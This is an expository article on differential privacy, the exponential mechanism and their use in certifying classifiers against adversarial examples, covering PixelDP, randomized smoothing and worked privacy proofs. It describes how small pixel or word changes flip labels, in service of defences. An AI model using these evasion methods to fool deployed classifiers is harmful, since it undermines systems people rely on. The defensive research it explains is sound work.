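# The exponential mechanism and other private selection rules as tools for certifying classifiers

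## Classifiers, small attacks and differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a randomised procedure can depend on any single record in a database. The exponential mechanism, a standard procedure that respects this limit, picks one option from a list at random, with better odds for options with higher scores. Computer scientists devised both so that organisations could publish statistics about people without exposing any one person. Since 2018, researchers have also used the same mathematics to prove that a small change to a picture or a sentence cannot alter the label a machine-learning model gives it.

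A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model gives every class a score between 0 and 1, the scores add up to 1, and the label is the class with the highest score. A road-sign model might give a photograph 0.7 for "stop", 0.2 for "yield" and 0.1 for "speed limit", and so return "stop". An attacker can change the label by altering the photograph so that another class scores highest, without making it look like a different sign.

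### Small changes that flip a label

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs changed too slightly for a person to see but enough to alter a network's prediction. The attacker searches for these changes rather than making them at random. The same altered pictures often fooled other networks, including ones with a different number of layers or different training pictures. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes such attacks as evasion, in which the attacker alters the input but not the trained model.

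In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed why tiny changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker moves every value by the same small step s, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. If the weights have average size m, the total shifts by s × m × n, so the shift grows with the number of values even though no single value moves by more than s. With s = 0.01 and m = 0.1, a thousand values give a shift of 1 and a hundred thousand give a shift of 100.

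They argued that neural networks behave enough like this simple model for the same method to work. Their attack computes which direction of change in each pixel increases the model's error, then moves each pixel one step in that direction. A step of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label that the image network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. On handwritten digits, a much larger step of 0.25 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

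Text classifiers are also vulnerable. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace words in film reviews with similar words. A normally trained model then classified only 8% of the reviews correctly as favourable or unfavourable.

### What the attacker may change

No defence can work against every change, since an unrestricted attacker could replace a photograph of a stop sign with one of a yield sign. Each guarantee therefore covers a perturbation set, which contains all the altered inputs the attacker is allowed to submit.

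For pictures, the set usually contains everything within a fixed distance of the original, measured by a norm, a rule that turns a list of pixel changes into one number. The l1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. If an attacker changes three pixels by 3, −4 and 0, the l1 size is 7, the l2 size is 5 and the l-infinity size is 4. The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is an l-infinity attack because it changes every pixel by only a small amount.

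*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives examples of what an attacker can change within an l2 distance of 1.0 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacker can change one pixel from black to white (255 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale), ten pixels by 80 steps each, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each.

These distances are used for convenience. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a lot, while a change in the light alters nearly all of them a little, and the norm of either change is a poor guide to whether a driver would notice it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concedes that a ball of fixed radius does not model what looks similar to people, but defends it because it makes the attacker's power explicit and reproducible.

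Words have no such sliding scale, so work on text defines the set by substitution. In *SAFER* (2020), every word has a list of synonyms that includes the word itself, and the attacker may replace each word with any other on its list. *S-GBT* (2026) uses word embeddings, which represent words as points in space, and builds each word's list from its nearest neighbours within a fixed distance. The resulting sets are finite, but a 20-word sentence with five options per word has 5^20 versions, about 95 trillion, so nobody can check a long review by running the classifier on every version.

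### Tested defences and proved ones

The obvious remedy is to train the model on attacked inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues did so, the error rate on their altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That is a large improvement against one method of attack, but it doesn't show how the model would perform against a better one. An attack is a search, as Zhao points out, so it can fail either because no input that fools the model exists or because the search missed it.

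Defences that rest on such tests have a poor record. Lecuyer and colleagues recount how a new attack broke distillation, a well-regarded defence, soon after its publication. Other researchers had argued that adversarial examples would hardly matter outside the laboratory, because the slightest camera movement rotates and rescales the picture, but a later attack survived both changes. In 2025, NIST still described many defences as empirical, adopted because they appear to work, and possibly open to undiscovered attacks.

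A certificate is a proof that no input in the perturbation set changes a given prediction. It covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, because the proof does not depend on how the attacker searches. The certified radius is the largest attack size for which the proof holds. The distance to the nearest input that changes the label is often greater, so a small certified radius may result from a weak proof or a fragile classifier.

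*Robust Privacy* (2026) sorts the methods into two families. Deterministic methods conservatively bound what the network can compute over the whole perturbation set. Jia and colleagues trained their models with such bounds and reached 75% accuracy on film reviews under attack, against 35% for a model trained on extra altered reviews instead. Probabilistic methods, which include those based on differential privacy, add randomness to the input and accept a small chance, chosen by the user, that a certificate is wrong.

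### Voting over noisy copies

Any ordinary classifier can serve as the base classifier for a smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, changes each copy at random, labels them all with the base classifier, and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues count votes in this way, while Lecuyer and colleagues average the base classifier's scores.

Suppose that, of 100 noisy copies of a photograph, the base classifier labels 80 "stop", 15 "yield" and 5 "speed limit". The smoothed classifier returns "stop". Now an attacker alters the photograph slightly. The noise moves each copy much further than the attacker did, so the noisy copies of the altered photograph look much like those of the original, and the vote might come out at 74, 20 and 6. If somebody can prove that no permitted attack moves any class's share by more than 20 percentage points, the matter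 is settled: "stop" keeps at least 60% and "yield" gets at most 35%. (The example treats the 100 votes as the exact shares.)

Voting makes such a proof possible. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried adding random noise only during training, with no vote at prediction time, and their attack still produced error rates of 86% to 90%. Random changes tend to cancel out, so they rarely resemble an attack, in which every change works towards the same end. Smoothing usually involves training on noisy pictures too, but the purpose is to help the base classifier recognise noisy copies.

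Calculating the exact vote shares would require infinitely many copies, so in practice they are estimated from a sample. When the lead in the sample is too small to trust, the procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it abstained on 12% of pictures when it used 100 copies of each and on 1% when it used 10,000. Certification requires more copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 per picture, which took 110 seconds, and accepted a 0.1% chance of error for each certificate.

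A certificate proves that a label is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that labeled every input "stop" would qualify for a certificate of unlimited radius on each one. The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a stated attack size. If a model labels eight out of ten pictures correctly and can certify six of those eight, its certified accuracy is 60%. One of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers had an ordinary accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at an l2 distance of 0.5.

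The remaining step is to prove that the shares cannot move far. *Position* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including differential privacy, and reports that analysing the worst case directly has given the best certificates. Differential privacy was the earliest of these methods, and its definition applies to any randomised procedure, including one that picks whole words at random.

### The privacy guarantee

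Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Call two databases x and y neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(y)\in S]+\delta .$$

The probabilities are over the coin flips inside M only. Either neighbour may take the place of x, so the inequality holds in both directions. When δ is 0, no output can be more than e^ε times as likely on one database as on the other. This factor is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 for ε = 1. A positive δ adds a fixed amount to the bound. With δ = 0.01, an output that never occurs on y may still occur on x up to one time in a hundred.

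Authors use different definitions of a one-record change. Dwork and Roth mostly count adding or removing a record, while others count changing its value. The second definition suits images, which have a fixed number of pixels.

Randomised response, a survey technique for embarrassing questions, is an example of differential privacy. The respondent flips a coin. On tails they answer truthfully. On heads they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A person whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A person whose true answer is "no" says "yes" only when both coins land heads, which has probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and the answer "no" gives the same ratio with the two people swapped. So e^ε = 3, and the technique is differentially private with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and δ = 0.

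The survey can still estimate the fraction p of the population that has the embarrassing property, because the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 40% of the answers are "yes", the estimate is p = 30%. More generally, if each answer matches the truth with probability q (at least one half), then ε = ln(q/(1 − q)). Raising q to 0.9 makes the survey more accurate but weakens privacy by raising ε to about 2.2. At q = 0.5, privacy is perfect, but the answers carry no information about the population.

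Certification relies on two consequences of the definition. The first is post-processing, which means that anything computed from a private output, without using the database again, keeps the same guarantee. Suppose we apply a function f to the output of M. Take any set S of final results, and let T be the set of outputs that f maps into S. Then f(M(x)) is in S exactly when M(x) is in T, and the definition already covers T. If f uses its own randomness, it amounts to a random choice among fixed functions, and the bound holds for each of them and therefore for their average. A classifier can therefore pass its input through a private random step and process the result with a network of any size and design, and the guarantee holds without any analysis of the network.

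The other consequence is group privacy, which covers databases that differ in k records. Changing the records one at a time gives a chain of neighbouring databases. Each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε). This bound can be exact, as in randomised response with five people, where ε = ln 3. If the true answer is "yes" for all of them, all five say "yes" with probability (3/4)^5, about 24%. If it is "no" for all of them, the probability is (1/4)^5, about 0.1%. The ratio is 3^5 = 243, which equals e^(5ε). A positive δ grows faster than in proportion to k, because each change also multiplies the δ terms from later in the chain by e^ε. Dwork and Roth give the total as k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ.

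### The input takes the place of the database

Lecuyer and colleagues applied differential privacy to small attacks on classifiers by treating the single input to be classified as the database and its pixels or words as the records. A clean input and its attacked version are neighbouring databases. The private procedure is a random step followed by the base classifier, and the privacy inequality limits how much an attack can change the probability of each label.

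The definition of differential privacy carries over to classifiers because it works with any measure of distance between databases, not only the number of records that differ. Two pictures can be neighbours if they lie within a fixed l1 or l2 distance of each other, and two sentences if they differ in one word. Group privacy extends the guarantee to larger attacks, but with the same amount of noise, doubling the size of the attack doubles ε.

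A limit from differential privacy also applies to classifiers. Dwork and Roth show that a procedure without randomness can be private only if it gives every database the same answer. If two databases had different answers, then changing one into the other a record at a time would reach a step where a single record changes the answer. Similarly, if a picture of a stop sign is changed into a picture of a yield sign one pixel at a time, some single pixel must flip the label. This is also true of a smoothed classifier if its vote shares are exact. Certificates therefore apply to one input at a time, and inputs close to a point where the label flips cannot have a certificate of any useful size.

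The random step protects the pixels or words of the input during prediction. It does not protect the training data, which the base classifier may have memorised in full. Protecting the training data is a separate use of differential privacy that adds noise to the training procedure, and Lecuyer and colleagues describe the two uses as completely different.

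## The exponential mechanism and its privacy guarantee

The usual way to make a numerical answer private is to add random noise to it. That works for a count of patients, where an error of two or three rarely matters, but a small error in a price can eliminate the seller's revenue. Dwork and Roth give the example of a seller with plenty of pumpkins and four bidders. Three will pay up to 100 cents for a pumpkin, and the fourth will pay up to 301. At a price of 100, all four buy, for revenue of 400 cents. (The book has 300 here, but the fourth bidder would buy at that price too.) At 101, only the fourth bidder buys, and revenue drops to 101. At 301, revenue is 301, and at 302 nobody buys.

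The best price also depends heavily on individual bidders. If one of the three low bidders leaves, a price of 100 cents earns 300 cents and a price of 301 cents earns 301 cents, so the best price rises from 100 to 301 cents.

In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), McSherry and Talwar address auctions with both problems, where one bidder can shift the best price a long way and a small error in the price can wipe out the revenue. Their exponential mechanism takes the possible prices as its options and scores each by the revenue it would bring, instead of adding noise to the price. This helps because the revenue at a fixed price is stable even when the best price is not. When the low bidder left, the best price moved by 201 cents, but the revenue at any one price changed by at most 100 cents.

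The same rule can choose between things that are not numbers. Smith (2023), in *Selection Problems, the Exponential Mechanism, and Report Noisy Max*, imagines students voting on a name for a course mascot. The organisers cannot add noise to a name, and adding it to every name's vote count works poorly because one student, who may vote for any number of names, can change all the counts. With 100 names and ε = 0.5, publishing the whole list privately takes noise of about 200 votes per name, which makes the counts useless in a class of ordinary size.

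### One rule in two notations

The exponential mechanism needs a candidate set R and a score u(x, r), which measures how good candidate r is for the data x. The sensitivity Δ is the most that any candidate's score can change between neighbouring inputs. Differences between candidates' scores on the same data, such as those for pumpkin prices of 301 and 302, don't count towards Δ and can be any size.

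In the form that most textbooks now use, the exponential mechanism M picks candidate r with probability

$$\Pr[M(x)=r]=\frac{\exp\left(\dfrac{\varepsilon\,u(x,r)}{2\Delta}\right)}{\sum_{r'\in R}\exp\left(\dfrac{\varepsilon\,u(x,r')}{2\Delta}\right)} .$$

The numerator is the candidate's weight, and the denominator, the normaliser, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rule is ε-differentially private, with δ = 0.

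Avigad's (2008) lecture slides, also titled *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, present McSherry and Talwar's original version, which gives each candidate r the weight exp(εq(d, r)) × μ(r). Here d is the data, q is the score, and the base measure μ is the weight each candidate has before anyone looks at the data. The privacy guarantee is then 2εΔ rather than ε.

Let η denote the original parameter, to distinguish it from the modern ε. If every candidate has the same starting weight and η = ε/(2Δ), the two forms give identical weights, and the original guarantee 2ηΔ equals ε. The modern form includes the division by 2Δ in the weight so that ε is the guarantee itself. Some authors use a weight of exp(εu/Δ), for which the general guarantee is 2ε, so the same ε in two papers may refer to guarantees that differ by a factor of two.

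In the pumpkin example, suppose the seller considers only the prices 100, 101, 301 and 302. Adding or removing one bidder changes the revenue at any price by at most that price, so Δ = 302. With ε = 1, each price has weight exp(revenue/604).

| Price (cents) | Revenue from 4 bidders | Probability with 4 bidders | Probability with 40 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 34% | 83% |
| 101 | 101 | 20% | 0.6% |
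| 301 | 301 | 29% | 16% |
| 302 | 0 | 17% | 0.1% |

The last column assumes ten times as many bidders of each kind. With four bidders, the rule is not much better than choosing a price at random, and the seller has a 17% chance of earning nothing. This is almost unavoidable because each bidder accounts for a large part of the revenue and the rule has to hide any one of them. With 400 bidders, the chance of missing the best price is about one in 13 million.

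The seller must fix the list of prices without looking at the bids. Suppose the list held only prices that somebody had bid, here 100 and 301. When the fourth bidder left, 301 would drop off the list and the probability of choosing it would fall from about 46% to zero, which violates ε-differential privacy for every finite ε.

In *Choosing things privately with the exponential mechanism*, Damien Desfontaines, writing as Ted, explains the choice of an exponential function with a poll in which the leading book has 50 votes and the runner-up has 49. Let ε = ln 2, so that one extra voter can at most double or halve any probability. One more vote for the runner-up would create a tie, and tied books should have equal chances, so the runner-up must already have about half the leader's chance. By the same reasoning, a book three votes behind needs about an eighth of the leader's chance. If every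 book gets the smallest chance consistent with privacy, its chance relative to the leader's halves with each vote it trails by, which makes it an exponential function of the score. This sketch ignores the effect of an extra vote on the other books' chances, which the 2 in the denominator of the mechanism's modern form accounts for.

### A vote, before and after one change

For example, three candidates have 30, 28 and 10 votes, and neighbouring inputs differ in one voter's choice. Each count changes by at most 1, so Δ = 1. With ε = 1, the weights are e^15, e^14 and e^5. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.731, 0.269 and 0.00003.

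Now one voter moves from the first candidate to the second. The counts become 29, 29 and 10, and the weights become e^14.5, e^14.5 and e^5.

| Candidate | Votes before | Probability before | Votes after | Probability after | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 0.731 | 29 | 0.500 | 1.46 |
| Second | 28 | 0.269 | 29 | 0.500 | 1.86 |
| Third | 10 | 0.000033 | 10 | 0.000037 | 1.13 |

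For ε = 1, no ratio may exceed e ≈ 2.718, and none does. The third candidate's votes and weight stayed the same, but its probability rose by 13% because the normaliser fell. A change in the data can therefore affect a candidate's probability through its weight and through the normaliser, and a proof of the guarantee has to bound both effects.

### The two factors in the proof

Let x and y be neighbouring inputs and r any candidate. Write w for a weight and N for a normaliser, each with the input it belongs to. The ratio of the two probabilities splits into a product:

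$$\frac{\Pr[M(x)=r]}{\Pr[M(y)=r]}=\frac{w_x(r)}{w_y(r)}\cdot\frac{N_y}{N_x}.$$

For neighboring datasets x and y, the ratio of the weights given to an output r is exp(ε(u(x, r) − u(y, r))/(2Δ)). The two scores differ by at most Δ, so this ratio is at most e^(ε/2).

The same reasoning bounds the normaliser. N_y is a sum with one weight per candidate, and each weight is at most e^(ε/2) times the matching weight in N_x, so N_y is at most e^(ε/2) times N_x. Multiplying the two factors gives e^(ε/2) × e^(ε/2) = e^ε.

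Summing the inequality over the candidates in a set extends it to sets of outcomes, as the definition of differential privacy requires. Swapping x and y gives the other direction. A base measure does not affect the bound because it is the same for both inputs, so it cancels in the ratio of weights and multiplies matching terms of the normalisers equally.

Both factors appear in the vote. The second candidate's extra vote multiplied its weight by e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, and the smaller normaliser contributed a factor of 1.13, so its probability rose by a factor of 1.86. The first candidate's weight fell by a factor of 1.65, but the smaller normaliser offset part of this, so its probability fell by a factor of 1.46.

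The factor e^ε in the bound cannot be made noticeably smaller without further assumptions about the score. Suppose ε = 1 and there are two candidates, with 30 and 10 votes. If one voter switches from the leader to the other, the trailing candidate's weight rises by a factor of e^0.5. The normaliser falls by nearly the same factor, because it consists almost entirely of the leader's weight. The trailing candidate's probability therefore rises from 0.0000454 to 0.0001234, a ratio of 2.718, which equals e^ε to three decimal places.

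### When one factor is enough

One such assumption is that the score is monotone, meaning that adding a record never lowers any candidate's score. Dwork and Roth give vote counts and the revenue from a fixed price as examples. Adding a record then multiplies each weight by a factor between 1 and e^(ε/2), so the normaliser, which is the sum of the weights, grows by a factor in the same range. Each candidate's probability is its weight divided by the normaliser. Since both grow by factors between 1 and e^(ε/2), the probability changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2) in either direction.

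The rule is then twice as private as the general theorem implies. Alternatively, the user can keep the guarantee at ε and drop the 2 from the weight, which makes the choice more accurate. The pumpkin seller with four bidders would then pick the best price 42% of the time instead of 34%, and would earn nothing 11% of the time instead of 17%.

This saving depends on what counts as a neighbour. Ted points out that it applies when a voter joins or leaves but not when a voter changes their choices, since one count can then rise while another falls. In the three-way vote, weights without the 2 give the second candidate a probability of 0.119 at first and 0.500 after one voter switches, a ratio of 4.2, which is well over e. An attack on a classifier is usually like a voter switching, because it replaces pixel values or words instead of adding new ones. A certificate based on the general theorem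 therefore needs the full factor of 2 unless someone proves more about the particular score.

The guarantee calculated from sensitivity can also be weaker than the privacy the mechanism actually provides. Adding the same amount to every candidate's score multiplies all the weights and the normaliser equally, so the probabilities stay the same. But if that amount depends on the data, Δ can change. Jinshuo Dong (2020), in *Exponential Mechanisms*, gives an example in which the data x and the output y are each 0 or 1. The scores x + y and 100x + y lead to the same rule, but their sensitivities are 1 and 100. The general theorem therefore gives a guarantee a hundred times weaker for the second score, even though x cancels out of both and the choice reveals nothing about it. Relying on the second sensitivity could add far too much randomness. Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Optimal Differential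 Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, avoid this by using bounded range, which compares how much the scores of different candidates change.

### Laplace noise as a special case

The second factor disappears if the normaliser is the same for every input, as in randomised response, the coin-flipping survey technique. The candidates are the answers "yes" and "no", and an answer scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. With a weight of exp(εu) and ε = ln 3, the true answer has weight 3 and the false one has weight 1, so their probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, as with the coins. The normaliser is 4 whichever answer is true, so only the weights affect the guarantee, which is ln 3 rather than 2 ln 3.

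Laplace noise, the standard noise for private statistics, works the same way with infinitely many candidates. Suppose the true answer to a query is the number f(x), which changes by at most Δ between neighbours. Let the candidates be all real numbers, and let the score be minus the distance from the truth, u(x, r) = −|f(x) − r|. If f(x) moves by at most Δ, its distance from any fixed r changes by at most Δ, so the score has sensitivity Δ as well. Now use the original form of the rule with η = ε/Δ and a uniform base measure. The probability density at r is proportional to

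$$\exp\left(-\frac{\varepsilon\,|f(x)-r|}{\Delta}\right).$$

This curve peaks sharply at the true answer f(x) and falls off exponentially on both sides. Drawing a number from it is the same as adding Laplace noise with scale Δ/ε to f(x).

The general theorem gives a guarantee of 2ηΔ = 2ε, although a direct proof for Laplace noise gives ε. Goldberg (2012), in *Notes on the Exponential Mechanism*, asks students to explain the difference, and Smith attributes it to the normaliser. With infinitely many candidates, the normaliser is the area under the curve of weights, which here is 2Δ/ε. Changing f(x) shifts the curve without changing its area. The general proof includes a factor to allow for a change in the normaliser, but here that factor is exactly 1, so only the weights' factor of e^ε remains.

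The argument works only if the candidates cover the whole number line. Suppose they are only the numbers from 0 to 1, the usual range for a pixel. A peak at 0.5 has both its tails inside the range, while a peak at 0 has only one. When the noise is narrow, the area under the peak at 0.5 is almost twice the area under the peak at 0, so the normaliser depends on the input. Adding ordinary Laplace noise and then moving any result outside the range to the nearest end avoids the problem, because the second step is post-processing.

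In a sense every procedure with δ = 0 is an exponential mechanism. Take any ε-private procedure and let a candidate's score be the logarithm of its probability. The exponential of the score is then the probability itself, so the rule reproduces the procedure. The privacy inequality limits the change in the logarithm to ε, so the score has sensitivity at most ε. Dong and colleagues call this a folklore result and add that the conversion can double the privacy parameter. The general theorem, applied to the new score, gives 2ε even though the original procedure is ε-private. Writing a procedure in this form therefore adds no privacy, and someone who knew only the form could underestimate how private the procedure is.

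### How good the chosen candidate is

A rule that ignored the data and chose uniformly would be perfectly private, so the guarantee has to come with some assurance about quality. Let u* be the best score that any candidate has for the data x, and let |R| be the number of candidates. For every t > 0,

$$\Pr\left[u(x,M(x))\le u^*-\frac{2\Delta}{\varepsilon}\bigl(\ln|R|+t\bigr)\right]\le e^{-t}.$$

To prove this, we call a candidate bad if its score is at least (2Δ/ε)(ln|R| + t) below u*. By the formula for the weight, a bad candidate weighs at most e^(−t)/|R| times as much as the best candidate. There are at most |R| bad candidates, so together they weigh at most e^(−t) times as much as the best one. The normaliser includes the best candidate's weight, so the probability of selecting a bad candidate is at most e^(−t).

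Smith applies the bound to the mascot vote, with 100 names, ε = 0.5 and Δ = 1. Setting t = ln 100 gives 99% confidence that the shortfall is less than 4 × (ln 100 + ln 100) ≈ 36.8 votes. By comparison, the method that publishes every count adds noise of about 200 votes per name. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of names, so with 10,000 names it would be about 55 votes.

The bound is uninformative for small differences in score. In the vote with counts of 30, 28 and 10, the second candidate is two votes short of the best, and the bound covers only shortfalls above 2 ln 3 ≈ 2.2. The rule picks that candidate 27% of the time. The third candidate is 20 votes short, so t = 10 − ln 3 ≈ 8.9 and the bound is about 0.00014, roughly four times the true probability.

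McSherry and Talwar's own bound is more flexible because it depends on how many candidates are nearly as good as the best. In Avigad's presentation, let S be the set of candidates whose scores are less than t short of u*, and let μ(S) be their share of the base measure. The chance of a shortfall of 2t or more is at most e^(−ηt)/μ(S), since each unit of base measure with that shortfall has at most e^(−ηt) times the weight of a unit inside S. If scores cannot be negative and t is large enough that this chance is at most t/u*, the expected score is at least u* − 3t.

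If all candidates have equal starting weights and only one is good, μ(S) is 1/|R| and the error bound again includes the logarithm of the list's length. When the candidates are prices, though, several are often good. Smith notes that if everyone will pay 70 cents for a song, 69 cents earns nearly as much. A finer list of prices adds good candidates as well as bad ones, so the share μ(S) need not shrink as the list grows.

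Both bounds apply to the score, which may not measure what the user cares about. Goldberg shows this with a private median, the middle number of a sorted list. A candidate's score is minus the number of entries that must be removed or added to make it the median, so replacing one entry counts as two changes. The rule works well on the list 1, 100, 102, 104, 105, 200, 365. The true median, 104, is e^ε times as likely to be chosen as 102, 103 or 105, and e^(2ε) times as likely as 100 or 101.

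In a list of four zeros and three entries of one million, the median is 0, but replacing a single zero can make any whole number from 1 to a million the median, so those numbers all score −2. If the candidates are the whole numbers from 0 to a million and ε = 1, the rule returns 0 about three times in a million and otherwise picks uniformly from the rest. The utility bound still holds because each of those numbers scores only 2 below the best, but a user who wanted a number close to the median learns almost nothing from the result.

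### The cost of scoring every candidate

With three candidates, it is easy to compute each score, turn it into a weight, add up the weights, and draw a candidate. But the sum of the weights, which is the normaliser, must include every candidate, even those that will almost never be chosen. Dwork and Roth warn that an efficient implementation may not exist when the candidate set is very large.

The set of possible sentences quickly gets that large. A 20-word sentence with five options per word has 95 trillion versions, and a computer that scored a million per second would need about three years to compute the normaliser. A certificate based on voting needs many random copies of each input. The copies of one input share a normaliser, so it need only be computed once, but an attacked sentence with different scores has a different normaliser.

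If the candidate set is infinite, the weights may not have a finite sum. Smith requires the sum, or the integral for a continuous set, to be finite for every possible input. Laplace noise meets this condition because its tails fall off fast enough. A score between 0 and 1 for every whole number would not meet it, because infinitely many weights of at least 1 add up to infinity.

Some scores allow exact sampling without listing every candidate. Laplace noise has a known formula, so a program can draw from it directly. If a sentence's score is a sum with a separate term for each word, the exponential of that score is a product, and the program can choose each word independently. The 20-word sentence then needs 100 weights instead of 95 trillion. This doesn't work when the score depends on how the words fit together, which is often what makes one sentence better than another.

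Adding Gumbel noise to each score and choosing the candidate with the highest total gives exactly the same probabilities as the exponential mechanism. Dwork and Roth also describe a close relative, report noisy max, which adds Laplace noise to each count and reveals only which noisy count is highest. Both methods avoid computing the normaliser, but they still need a score for every candidate.

One shortcut is to score only a manageable subset of the candidates and apply the formula to those. The proof still holds if the subset is the same for all neighbouring inputs, because this is just an exponential mechanism with a smaller candidate set. If the subset depends on the input, a candidate can have a positive probability for one input and zero for its neighbour, which violates the privacy guarantee. This happened in the pumpkin example, where removing a bidder also removed a price from the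 candidates.

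## How a privacy inequality certifies a prediction

Lecuyer and colleagues released their method, PixelDP, in 2018 and presented it at a security conference in 2019. It was the first certified defence to run on a network as large as Inception, Google's image classifier, and on a dataset as large as ImageNet. Earlier certified defences relied on details of a network's design, such as its activation functions, and had worked only on small networks. Cohen and colleagues soon published a tighter proof for Gaussian noise, so PixelDP's certificates are no longer the best available. PixelDP's derivation is still useful because it works with any private random step.

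### From probabilities to average scores

The privacy inequality limits how much the probability of an outcome can change. PixelDP, however, returns the class with the highest expected score, meaning the score averaged over all possible draws of the noise. The first step is therefore to turn the limit on probabilities into a limit on expected scores.

Let A be an (ε, δ)-private procedure whose output always lies between 0 and 1, such as a network's score for "stop". Let x be a clean picture and x′ an attacked version within the permitted distance. Then

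$$\mathbb{E}[A(x)]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[A(x')]+\delta .$$

The proof computes the average of a random number between 0 and 1 as the area under a curve. The curve shows the probability that the number exceeds t, for each threshold t from 0 to 1. For example, suppose a score is 0.2 half the time and 0.6 the other half. It always exceeds thresholds below 0.2, and it exceeds those between 0.2 and 0.6 half the time. The area is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is the average of 0.2 and 0.6.

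"The score exceeds t" describes a set of outputs, so the privacy inequality applies at every threshold t. The probability that the score exceeds t on input x is therefore at most e^ε times the same probability on x′, plus δ. For scores between 0 and 1, integrating this probability over t from 0 to 1 gives the expected score, so the expected scores obey the same inequality. If scores could be as large as b, the last term would be bδ.

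Roth (2014) proved this property for δ = 0 in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, with a bidder's utility in place of a class score. Roth also proved the converse, that a procedure is ε-private if the average of every non-negative utility function changes by at most a factor of e^ε. Lecuyer and colleagues later called the property rather obvious but believed that nobody had stated it before.

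The bound on the average output requires that outputs are never negative. Suppose a procedure returns 1 or −1 with equal probability on one input, and with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 on a neighbouring input. Neither probability changes by more than a factor of 1.25, but the average moves from 0 to 0.2, and no factor can bound a change from 0. An early version of the PixelDP paper got this case wrong. The mistake did not affect classifiers, whose scores are never negative, and the corrected version bounds the positive and negative parts separately.

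### How large a lead is enough

On the clean picture, the top class has expected score s₁ and the runner-up has s₂. An attacker wants to lower the top class's score and raise the runner-up's, so the proof applies the inequality once in each direction.

With the clean picture on the left, the inequality limits the fall of the top score. On the attacked picture, that score is still at least (s₁ − δ)/e^ε. With the attacked picture on the left, the inequality limits the rise of every other score to at most e^ε·s₂ + δ. The label cannot change if the first number is larger than the second. Multiplying both by e^ε and moving δ across gives the condition

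$$s_1\;>\;e^{2\varepsilon}s_2+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

The condition has two factors of e^ε, one to allow for a fall in the top score and the other for a rise in the rival score. They are separate from the two factors of e^(ε/2) in the privacy proof for the exponential mechanism, which multiply to a single e^ε. A certificate built on that mechanism therefore has one 2 in the weights and another in the condition.

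Suppose δ = 0 and the expected scores are 0.8 for "stop" and 0.1 for "yield". The condition becomes e^(2ε) < 8, so ε must be below ½ ln 8, or about 1.04. At that value, e^ε is about 2.83, so the "stop" score could fall to 0.8/2.83 and the "yield" score could rise to 0.1 × 2.83, both about 0.283.

That worst case is slightly too pessimistic. If a third class has the remaining 0.1, its score can rise to at most 0.283, so the three scores would add up to at most 0.85. Scores must add up to 1, so no attack can produce this result. We get a better bound by applying the same inequality to the combined score of all classes other than "stop", which is 0.2. Their total cannot rise above 0.2e^ε, so "stop" keeps at least 1 − 0.2e^ε. This is greater than the maximum score for "yield", 0.1e^ε, as long as ε is below ln(10/3), or about 1.20.

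A positive δ increases the lead the top score needs. PixelDP's main experiments used ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 for the attack size each network was built to resist. With these values, the top score must exceed 0.19 plus 7.39 times the runner-up's score. With only two classes, this requires a top score above 0.90.

### Where the noise goes

The condition gives the largest ε that a prediction can tolerate, and the noise determines what size of attack this ε covers. The simplest choice is independent Laplace noise of scale b on every pixel. As with a single private number, changing one pixel by c changes the probabilities by a factor of at most e^(c/b). The factors for different pixels multiply, so their exponents add, and an attack of l1 size L gives ε = L/b.

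In the example, ε can be as large as 1.04. With noise of scale 0.25, the certified l1 radius is 0.25 × 1.04, or about 0.26. On the usual 0-to-255 scale, this allows 66 steps of change in total. The attacker can use them all on one pixel or spread them over several. The noise moves each pixel by 64 steps on average.

A certificate also gives the input some privacy, because anyone who sees only the label "stop" cannot tell which picture within the certified radius produced it. *Robust Privacy* uses certificates for this purpose, deriving privacy from robustness, which is the reverse of PixelDP.

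For l2 attacks, PixelDP uses Gaussian noise, which follows the normal bell curve. Far out in the tails, a small shift of this curve changes the density by an arbitrarily large factor, so no finite ε covers every outcome. The δ term accounts for the rare outcomes where the factor is too large. The standard deviation is

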